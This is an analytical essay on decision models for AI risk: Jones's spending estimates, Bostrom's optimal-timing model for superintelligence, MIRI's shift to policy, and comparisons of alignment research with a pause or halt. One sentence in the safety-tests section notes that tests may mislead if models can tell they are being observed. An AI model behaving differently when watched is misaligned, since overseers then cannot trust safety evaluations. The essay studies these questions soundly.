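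Jones also draws δ0 and φ independently, so his simulations leave out any tendency for the danger to be greatest when alignment is unsolvable. The same problem distorted estimates in Rethink Priorities' model. The link between unsolvability and danger could be weaker than many people assume. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. If it might not, a high u doesn't necessarily imply a high risk.

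Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that people value avoiding extinction as the sum of the individual lives lost. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of US spending on asteroid deflection bought a 12-in-a-million reduction, over ten years, in the chance of a strike that would wipe out the US population. That implies about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Putting her figure into his published equation would reduce the best budget to zero for every value of u.

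Chevalier argues that the low spending could occur even if people care about extinction, because they may be bad at judging tiny probabilities. Countries also have an incentive to leave the cost to others, because one country's spending protects everyone. Jones values only the lives of a country's own citizens, so his figures would give a government reason to spend even if it ignored the benefits to other countries. But that government might still hope that another would pay first.

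The other objection is that the baseline ignores future people. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the total value at stake triples. The best budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the u at which it reaches zero rises from 0.88 to 0.96. If the model includes all ten years of lost consumption as a cost and the risk is 1%, a country that counted only people alive today would spend nothing, while one that also counted the next generation would spend something as long as u was below about 0.6.

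## Bostrom's model of how long to delay superintelligence

A society can also delay superintelligence until research has made AI less dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), works out how long a delay is worthwhile. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and ageing itself, so some people who could have benefited will die during any delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

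The paper takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standpoint also counts future generations, including people who will never live if AI causes extinction. Bostrom is well known for impersonal arguments about extinction risk and had planned to include an impersonal analysis, but he left it out because the paper was already long.

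### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if

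(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97

On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. The threshold depends on how much life a success would add, and it would fall to 33% if people gained only 20 years. Bostrom told a commenter that reading the 97% as an acceptable risk would be highly misleading, because this first model leaves out too much.

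### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, since research may lower the risk in the meantime. In the paper's timing model, m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m1 is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). The risk of catastrophe is p0 today and falls by a fixed percentage each year. If it falls by 10% a year, the continuous rate of decline, r, is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Launching after t years gives an expected number of years of life equal to

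(1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. The total is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows the formula's results for a starting risk of 50%.

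| Yearly safety progress | Best delay | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 69% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

A person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year of delay. This matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so at a 50% risk of failure, the delay lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by about 1.25 percentage points. If progress cuts the risk by 1% a year, the risk falls by only half a point in the first year, which is too little to justify waiting. If progress cuts it by 10% a year, it falls by 5 points in the first year. Each later cut removes fewer points, however, and once the risk is down to 19%, the gain no longer makes up for the loss. If progress cuts the risk by 50% a year, little risk remains after four years. The best delay is therefore longest when progress is fairly slow. For a starting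 risk of 50%, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when progress is about 8% a year.

In this model, people who repeat the calculation every year still launch eventually, because the formula sets a level of risk at which to launch and the risk gets closer to that level every year. A commenter had worried that they would put off the launch forever.

In the model, never launching is best only if research makes no progress and the risk is above 97%. At a risk of 99%, for example, launching gives an average of 14 years of life, compared with 40 for not launching. But if progress is even 0.1% a year, it is best to launch after 58 years, when the risk has fallen to 93%.

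The best delay also differs between people. With 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives about four months for someone with 10 expected years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that prioritizing the worst off would shorten the delay.

### Adding a chance that alignment is unsolvable

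In Bostrom's timing model, research either reduces the risk at a known rate or doesn't reduce it at all. The following calculations extend the model to someone who isn't sure which is true. Suppose that with probability u alignment is unsolvable and a launch always ends in catastrophe, whenever it happens. Otherwise the risk starts at p0 and falls as before. The best delay becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[(1 − u)p0(m0 + r)/((1 − u)m0 − m1)]

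With 10% progress and p0 = 0.5, the delay is 9.4 years at u = 0, 9.7 years at u = 0.5 and 12.3 years at u = 0.9. If u is above about 0.97, launching is never worthwhile.

The credence u that alignment is unsolvable hardly changes the best launch date until it reaches about 0.9, because the benefit of waiting and the main loss from it are both multiplied by (1 − u). If alignment is unsolvable, research can't make a launch safer, and people who die before the launch don't lose 1,400 years of life, because the launch would have killed them anyway. Waiting also gives people a few more years of ordinary life before a launch that is bound to fail, but that gain is small compared with even a 10% chance of 1,400 years. At u = 0.9, launching after 12.3 years gives an average of 99 years of life, compared with 70 for launching immediately and 40 for never launching.

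Alignment could also be unsolvable in a less deadly sense, where research can't reduce the risk but a launch might still turn out well. In the earlier three-world example, the risk in the unsolvable world was 90%. The table shows the best delay for three values of that risk, with p0 still at 0.5 and progress still at 10% if alignment is solvable.

| u | Launch always fails if unsolvable | 90% risk if unsolvable | 50% risk if unsolvable |
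|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 0.5 | 9.7 years | 8.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.9 | 12.3 years | 4.5 years | none |
| 0.98 | never launch | none | none |

A higher u lengthens the delay in the first of these cases and shortens it in the others. The threshold is again 97%. If launching with alignment unsolvable carries a higher risk than that, it is worse than never launching, so it is better to put it off. Below 97%, launching is still worth the risk from the person-affecting standpoint, and waiting can't improve the odds. Someone who is nearly sure that alignment is unsolvable could therefore want either no launch or an immediate one, depending on how likely an unaligned superintelligence is to kill everyone.

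These results also depend on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as one today. Bostrom's later models usually discount future years by 3% a year, which makes 1,400 expected years worth about 33 and 40 worth about 18. A successful launch is then worth only 1.8 times as much as no launch, instead of 35 times, and u matters much more. If launches always fail in the unsolvable world, the best delay rises from 11.3 years at u = 0 to 15 years at 0.2 and 29 years at 0.4. Above 0.44, launching is never worthwhile. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, as several of Bostrom's models assume, the cut-off rises to 0.72. His conclusion that delays should be modest is therefore less secure for someone who discounts the future and has substantial doubts that alignment is solvable.

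### If future generations count

From an impersonal standpoint, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first, because later people can still enjoy the benefits of superintelligence even if some individuals die during the delay. In Bostrom's summary of a 2021 model by Binder, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly level of that risk.

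The difference is large. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year (an invented figure) and a successful launch would remove them. With 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best from this standpoint if they lower existential risk.

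The credence at which launching stops being worthwhile also changes. If a launch always fails when alignment is unsolvable, no launch can be worthwhile once u exceeds

1 − (value of the future without superintelligence / value of the future with it)

For people alive today, the ratio is 40/1,400, which gives the cut-off of 0.97. Someone who thinks humanity could have a future half as good without superintelligence should reject any launch when u is above 0.5. For someone who thinks nearly everything valuable in the long run depends on superintelligence, the cut-off is close to 1, but they should still be willing to wait much longer than Bostrom's main results suggest.

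Even partly adopting the impersonal standpoint can change the answer. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, the best delay for purely self-interested people is eight months. The sacrifice extends it to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. People who made this sacrifice would still expect to live another 1,008 years. The same sacrifice lengthened every delay in Bostrom's table by at least four years.

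This is probably the most useful reply, because it keeps Bostrom's assumptions and shows how little concern for future people is needed to change the result. However, the extra years improve safety only if research is making progress.

### If waiting reveals whether a solution exists

So far, u has stayed fixed during the delay. If people learned whether alignment is solvable before launching, they could avoid a launch that was certain to fail. The next table extends the model again, assuming that a definite answer arrives within 9.4 years, that progress is 10% a year with p0 = 0.5, and that a launch always fails if alignment is unsolvable.

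| u | Expected years of life without the answer | Expected years of life with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 459 | 475 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 127 |
| 0.98 | 40 | 57 |

Learning whether alignment is solvable brings a modest gain at u = 0.5, because avoiding a doomed launch saves people only the 40 years they would have lived without superintelligence. At u = 0.98, people should never launch if they can't learn the answer, but if they can, they should wait for it and launch if alignment turns out to be solvable.

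A later answer can still be worth waiting for. Someone with a u of 0.5 should be willing to wait up to about 15 years for it, rather than launch without it after 9.7 years. At a u of 0.9, the limit is about 32 years. But if an unsolvable problem carried only a 50% risk, learning that it was unsolvable would be a reason to launch at once, since there would be nothing left to wait for.

### Safety tests

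Bostrom models a less decisive kind of learning. He divides development into the years before AGI is available and a possible pause before it is fully deployed. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can finally study the actual system. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year from then on.

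With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts between 3.6 months and 4.1 years, depending on the scenario. In several scenarios, the best strategy is to reach AGI sooner than the default and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He then makes the initial risk uncertain. The chance of catastrophe when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the true risk, and researchers run a test each time that work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. A system whose current risk is 40% has a 40% chance of failing the test.

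The decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the seven levels after each test. The first test comes after about ten weeks. If the system fails, the probability that it started at the 99% level rises from 14% to 28%, and if it passes, that probability falls to 5%. A single test is fairly weak evidence, but repeated failures distinguish the most dangerous systems from the rest.

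The best plan is then a policy rather than a fixed date, because the decision to launch depends on the results so far. Bostrom finds the policy by working backwards from the end of the period in steps of 0.05 years, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting at each step. If AGI is available immediately and progress slows to 5% after the first 1.3 years, the average wait is 1.4 years for systems that start at a 1% risk and 8.9 years for those that start at 99%.

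On average, testing delays the launch in that scenario from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows only to 10%, testing instead brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Expected utility rises by 3–4% in these two scenarios and by less than 2% in the other six. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how rare and insensitive his tests are. He also stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

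The model doesn't include the possibility that alignment is unsolvable. All seven levels of risk fall at the same proportional rate, so even a system that starts at 99% risk becomes safer with work. The tests can show how dangerous a system is but not whether research can make it safer. Progress triggers the tests, so they would stop if progress stopped.

A test scheduled for a fixed date could provide some of the missing evidence. To extend the model with invented numbers, suppose u is 0.5, the risk starts at 50% either way, and it falls by 10% a year only if alignment is solvable. The chance of passing a test after ten years is then 83% if alignment is solvable and 50% if it isn't. A pass would lower u to 0.38, and a failure would raise it to 0.74. The results are informative in this way only if the test measures the real risk, which is doubtful if models can tell when people are observing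 them.

### How a pause could backfire

All of these models treat the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set. In practice, people would have to bring about a delay through companies, laws or treaties, and Bostrom lists many ways in which the attempt could do harm:

- The pause comes too early, looks pointless, and makes people less willing to pause later.
- Bad regulation adds paperwork without reducing the main risks.
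- Development moves underground, to less careful developers, or into military programmes exempt from the rules.
- Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- Attention to AI's strategic importance intensifies competition between countries.
- Some parties to an agreement cheat, or accusations of cheating cause a conflict.
- The economy suffers, and people become more pessimistic and more hostile to one another.
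- The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce.
- Enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus, which pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Campaigning leads to extremism, or provokes AI companies into closing ranks and sidelining safety researchers.
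- A temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.

Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate their likelihood. He also mentions potential benefits, such as more funding for safety work as a milder alternative to a pause.

A high u makes some of these dangers less serious and others more so. A permanent ban is a great loss if alignment is solvable but the best available outcome if a launch is certain to fail, which is part of the case for a lasting halt. Longer exposure to existing systems is worse if research achieves nothing. Gan separates the danger of developing a stronger model from the danger of keeping current ones in use. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues, and without progress on safety nothing offsets it.

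*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a newer model that quantifies cheating and hardware growth. In its baseline, a country that broke a mutual pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of compliance, it would need less than six, because available computing power keeps growing. The latest review date the agreement can support is about 19 months in. Yet a two-year mutual pause that holds lowers the chance of global catastrophe from 80% under racing to 6.7%.

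Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause by the leader alone can last up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe. That is much better than racing but much worse than a pause that both sides keep. A pause this short also gives little time to learn whether alignment is solvable.

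### Replies to the paper

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises the paper for leaving out consent. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views of AI, thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He worries that policymakers and AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead.

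Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related point on the forum that the model counts only the length and quality of people's own lives, while people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue. He argued that in the surgery comparison, a social planner would be deciding on the operation without regard to the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that patients can decide for themselves and still want an analysis of the trade-offs. He added that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

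Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, attacked the person-affecting standpoint itself. He argued that people in any earlier generation who followed it would have had to gamble humanity's whole future on a slight chance of immortality. He also objected that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the condition they depend on. For example, the surgery comparison appears in the conclusions as simply "the appropriate analogy". Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the standpoint as a complete view, and that ethics may require studying one element at a time. He thinks governments, which spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, are closer to the person-affecting standpoint than to an impersonal one.

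It is reasonable to work out what a standpoint implies without believing it, and many people care most about those now alive. But Habryka's complaint about missing conditions is fair, because the choice of standpoint accounts for most of the difference between a delay of a few years and one of several decades.

Another commenter pointed out that a nearly aligned AI could produce something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Including such outcomes in the model would lower the acceptable risk, possibly by a lot. A different commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, though Bostrom acknowledges that such advances could greatly lengthen the best delay. In his example, a foreseeable 90% fall in the rate of ageing could justify waiting 50 years.

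That omission also affects how much doubt about solvability matters. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the formula's best delay at a 50% risk and 10% progress would rise from 9.4 years to 24. The same increase would lower the credence that alignment is unsolvable above which launching is never worthwhile from 0.97 to 0.86, assuming a launch always fails when alignment is unsolvable.

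## MIRI's move from alignment research to policy

Bostrom's model is for someone who can set the launch date. An organisation that wants a delay must decide whether to spend its money on obtaining one or on alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, worked mainly on technical research for most of its history before making policy and public communication its priority. It switched because it expected a solution to alignment to come too late, though its leaders do not think one is impossible.

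### How MIRI changed its priorities

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a large new programme of engineering-heavy research. By December 2020 its head, Nate Soares, was writing that the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI started to scale back its research.

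In January 2024 MIRI announced a new strategy with three objectives: policy, communications and research. It expected research to come last. The policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

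Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an agreement. Its hope that anyone would find a solution in time then fell, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI's hope for an agreement rose because the public and politicians took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. At a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

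MIRI moved to policy because alignment research, there and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", according to its year-end update for 2024. The following year Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, compares several paths the world could take and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an off switch followed by a halt. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the team drafted a treaty-like text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used to train AI, track AI chips to verify the cap, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, while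 letting people keep using current AI.

MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. That budget counts most of its governance work as research, and MIRI says it still does a small amount of alignment research. It did not know whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for governance and outreach. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, but $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor then roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

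### Too late or impossible

Yudkowsky (2022) wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he was not claiming alignment would be beyond human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. Without it, he argued, they have to get the answer right in limited time and on the first attempt that matters, because a failed attempt kills everyone.

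His standard for success is also low. He would accept an AI that could carry out one hugely useful engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He has a low u and an even lower estimate of the chance of success in time. He and Soares think that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. That plan makes sense only if smarter people could solve the problem.

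Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the possibility of unsolvability more seriously in an essay for a competition run by Open Philanthropy. They think the basic problem is predicting what an AI system will do, since nobody can call a system aligned without knowing what it will tend to bring about. They start from the premise that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If people had a fairly simple procedure that predicted with certainty whether a very intelligent system would behave safely, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result in advance. This would contradict the premise, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

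Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this rules out only certainty. People can often predict their own choices with fair confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But the two doubt that probable safety is good enough when everyone's life is at stake, and they know of no method that gives reliable error margins for such predictions. They also cite a theorem from control theory, which they take to imply that anything able to control a system must be about as complex as that system, and such a controller would need checking too.

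The argument could justify a high u for someone who thinks a solution must guarantee safety. It does very little to justify one by Yudkowsky's standard, which allows as much as a 50% chance of disaster.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if the prediction problem is insoluble, safety researchers should work on preventing AGI. Researchers would need to tell dangerous AI research from harmless research, and governments would need to suppress the dangerous kind. MIRI's governance team already does something close to this. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider their argument too tentative to discourage anyone from safety research now, and ask only that some money and effort go to the possibility that AGI can't be made safe.

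### Comparing research with a halt

MIRI has not published a calculation behind its choice. The following model is a reconstruction with invented figures. Give a future with aligned superintelligence a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let s be the chance that developers succeed without a halt if alignment is solvable, so that going ahead is worth (1 − u)s on average. If one more unit of research raises s by a, it is worth

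a(1 − u)

A lasting halt is a prohibition with no planned end. Let h be the value of a world in which the halt holds, and suppose that one unit of political work makes a halt more likely by b. The halt replaces a gamble worth (1 − u)s with a world worth h, so the work is worth

b[h − (1 − u)s]

A temporary pause is a delay after which development resumes. If research during the pause raises s by g, political work that makes the pause more likely by b is worth

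b(1 − u)g

The table gives each value as a multiple of a, assuming s = 0.5, h = 0.6, g = 0.2 and a = b.

| u | Research | Temporary pause | Lasting halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Research is worth ten times as much as work for a lasting halt at u = 0, but the two are equal at u = 0.6. Work for a halt is worth more at the higher u, even though the halted world itself is no better, because the chance of aligned superintelligence that a halt gives up is worth only 0.2, down from 0.5 at u = 0.

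A temporary pause loses value at the same rate as research as u rises, because in this model a pause helps only by giving people time to find a solution, which must exist for them to find it. But a pause may be much easier to obtain than a lasting halt. If it were five times easier, work for a pause would be worth as much as research at every u, and work for a halt would overtake both at u = 0.6. "Slowing down AI" can therefore mean two policies that u affects in opposite ways.

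The result is sensitive to h. If a halted world is worth only 0.3, research is the better choice until u reaches 0.8, and a halt does harm whenever u is below 0.4. If we count only the expected lifespans of people alive today, Bostrom's figures put h at about 0.03, and research is the better choice until u is about 0.98. MIRI acknowledges this loss, writing that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

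MIRI's conclusion can hold even if u is low. Suppose u is 0 but s, the chance of success in time, is only 5%. On an S-shaped success curve like Cook and Corlouer's, a unit of research adds about a fifth as much at 5% as at 50%, because the curve is much flatter there. Research is then worth 0.19 and work for a halt 0.55, nearly three times as much. With s at 0.5, u would have to be 0.82 to produce the same ratio.

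The comparison depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under the logarithmic returns of Cotton-Barratt's box model, a low s does not make further research less productive. Research would still be worth 1, almost twice as much as the halt. Someone who agrees with MIRI that success in time is unlikely could therefore still prefer research if they think early progress on a hard problem counts for as much as late progress.

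MIRI also wants the halt to end eventually. Stewart writes in its newsletter that the halt should last "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". That makes it more valuable if alignment is solvable. If we raise the value of a halted world from 0.6 to 0.8 in that case, and leave it at 0.6 otherwise, the value of working for a halt triples at u = 0 and the break-even point falls from 0.6 to 0.54. But a halt gives researchers more time, not more attempts. Yudkowsky thinks that having to succeed on the first critical try would be a terrible challenge even with no time limit, so 0.8 may be too high for someone who shares his view.

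A person who thinks alignment is unsolvable gets no benefit from the exit and needs the halt to last indefinitely. If a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. Such a halt could last long enough for people to find a solution if one exists, but otherwise it would only postpone the catastrophe. A high u is therefore a reason to want a halt more, but also to expect less from any halt that is realistically obtainable.

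### Assuming that alignment is solvable

Some people set aside doubts about whether alignment is solvable. They reason that if it is impossible, nothing they do matters, so they may as well act as if it is possible.

This is correct for a choice between research agendas. Suppose one agenda would add 2 percentage points to the chance of success if alignment is solvable and another would add 1. Multiplying both by (1 − u) leaves the first twice as good at any u below 1. Cook and Corlouer's advice to plan spending as if the problem were hard but solvable works for the same reason. Exceptions include work that keeps some value even if alignment is unsolvable, such as monitoring that would prevent some disasters without a full solution.

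The reasoning fails at its first step when the choice is between research and a halt, because a halt matters most if alignment is impossible. Someone with a u of 0.9 who assumes alignment is solvable will read the table's top row and choose research. Their work is then worth 0.1, whereas work for a halt would have been worth 0.55.

Yudkowsky criticized a broader form of this habit in April 2022. People who meet an unwelcome fact tend to say that if it is true they are doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is false. He objected that nobody does this only once. Suppose a researcher assumes that alignment is solvable (a 40% chance), that their own approach is right (30%), and that developers will adopt it in time (30%). If those chances are independent, the researcher is planning for a world with a probability under 4%. Yudkowsky thought such an argument could justify staking everything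 on an improbable assumption at most once. He also thought that plans made this way often do harm in the real world, partly by taking resources from better ones.

In the same post, he suggested judging work by how much it raises the log odds of survival, a measure he called dignity. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. That may help people keep working when the outlook is bad, but it can't help them choose between doing research and seeking a halt, because for small gains the scale multiplies the value of both by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

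*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepts for the sake of argument that doom is likely and that log odds are the right target, but calls the framing demotivating. In card games, an out is a card that would still win the hand for a losing player. Playing as if that card were coming is good advice when only one card can help. Someone with a high u has at least two outs, a solution they doubt exists and a halt they doubt governments will agree to, and has to compare how likely each is.

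*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes the same comparison for problems that would remain after alignment was solved, such as the welfare of AI systems and the misuse of superintelligence. It recommends a pause, despite doubts about whether one is achievable or would help, because the doubts about the alternatives are stronger. Like MIRI's choice, this recommendation depends on the other options looking poor, so it is only as reliable as the estimates for those options.

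### The case for continuing research

Lisa Thiergart, who managed research at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the new strategy. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought that MIRI's comparative advantage lay more in research. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought persuading decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. In the model, this means that a and b depend on who does the work, so political work could be the better use of the average dollar even if it is the wrong job for people with rare technical skills.

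A commenter on the strategy thought that MIRI had given up on research too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed that absolute rest existed, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. If alignment is like that, a few more independent thinkers could be very valuable even though the field seems stuck. This is a reason to think that *a* is high, especially for people who would try something new.

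Another commenter worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was very hard and the field then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to its other warnings. Someone on MIRI's side replied that alignment was very hard as far as they could tell, and that otherwise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". The risk to MIRI's credibility no longer looks hypothetical, since Leike argued in January 2026 that alignment increasingly looks solvable.

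In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought that researchers had faced a similar limit before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and that the theoretical work of those years, including MIRI's, achieved little.

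In the model, this is a claim that g is small or negative. Yudkowsky agrees that people solve hard problems through repeated attempts. He and Belrose disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to one powerful enough to kill everyone. Belrose thinks they mostly will, as long as progress is gradual and each generation of AI can help align the next. Yudkowsky expects many of the important problems to appear only once a system is dangerous.

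The automated audits and experiments of 2025 and 2026 support Belrose on one point, since they needed models that a 2023 pause would have prevented. A pause that began now would hinder alignment research less, because researchers would have far stronger models to study. If alignment is unsolvable, a pause could not make them miss a solution.

Belrose's other objections don't depend on whether alignment is solvable. Two of them, improving hardware and underground development, are also on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire. Most pause proposals leave out hardware, and the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. Belrose calculated that at this rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Belrose also expected countries outside the agreement to keep developing AI, and the least cautious researchers to join labs based there, perhaps remotely.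 Yudkowsky had similarly argued in *AGI Ruin* that if the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. MIRI's draft agreement tries to address this objection by restricting research as well as training.

### When a pause doesn't end

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, put a 10–50% chance on legal restrictions holding back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might intend a short pause and then extend it, as Germany did when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett thinks an extension would be the default if companies had to prove their systems safe, because he sees no way to do so and doubts anyone will find one for decades.

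This connects his argument to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. If they are right that nobody can ever prove a highly intelligent system safe, then a pause that ends only with a proof would never end. That is an advantage for someone with a high u, but for someone who thinks alignment is solvable and never provable, it would mean giving up a good future because of a test that was impossible to pass. The condition for ending a pause therefore matters at least as much as its planned length.

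Barnett's main worry is enforcement. He reports estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years and that, at least in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $10,000. Governments would have to stop or slow both trends. Improvements in algorithms can come from small experiments and published papers, so stopping them could require so much surveillance that Barnett calls it a global police state. He also points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though the reward for defecting is much smaller there than it would be with AI.

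He accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. Surveillance of this kind would lower h, the value of a halted world, and the difficulty of enforcement would lower b. Both would fall further the longer the halt had to last, which is a particular problem for anyone who wants a halt because they think alignment is impossible.

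Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful. They observe that political will has greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They suggest that companies that rent out computing power could screen for dangerous AI projects, as some biotech firms screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they admit that none of the options is appealing. Their analogy is probably strongest while training a frontier model still takes large, visible data centres, and it weakens as training becomes cheaper.

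### Has governance become more tractable?

The model shows how much b matters. When s is 0.5 and h is 0.6, the break-even u depends on how productive political work is compared with research.

| Political work compared with research (b/a) | u at which work for a lasting halt is equally valuable |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.94 |
| One half | 0.76 |
| Equal | 0.6 |
| Double | 0.4 |

In 2023, many people would have put themselves in the first row of the table. The events of 2026 are a reason to move down it, though it is hard to say how far.

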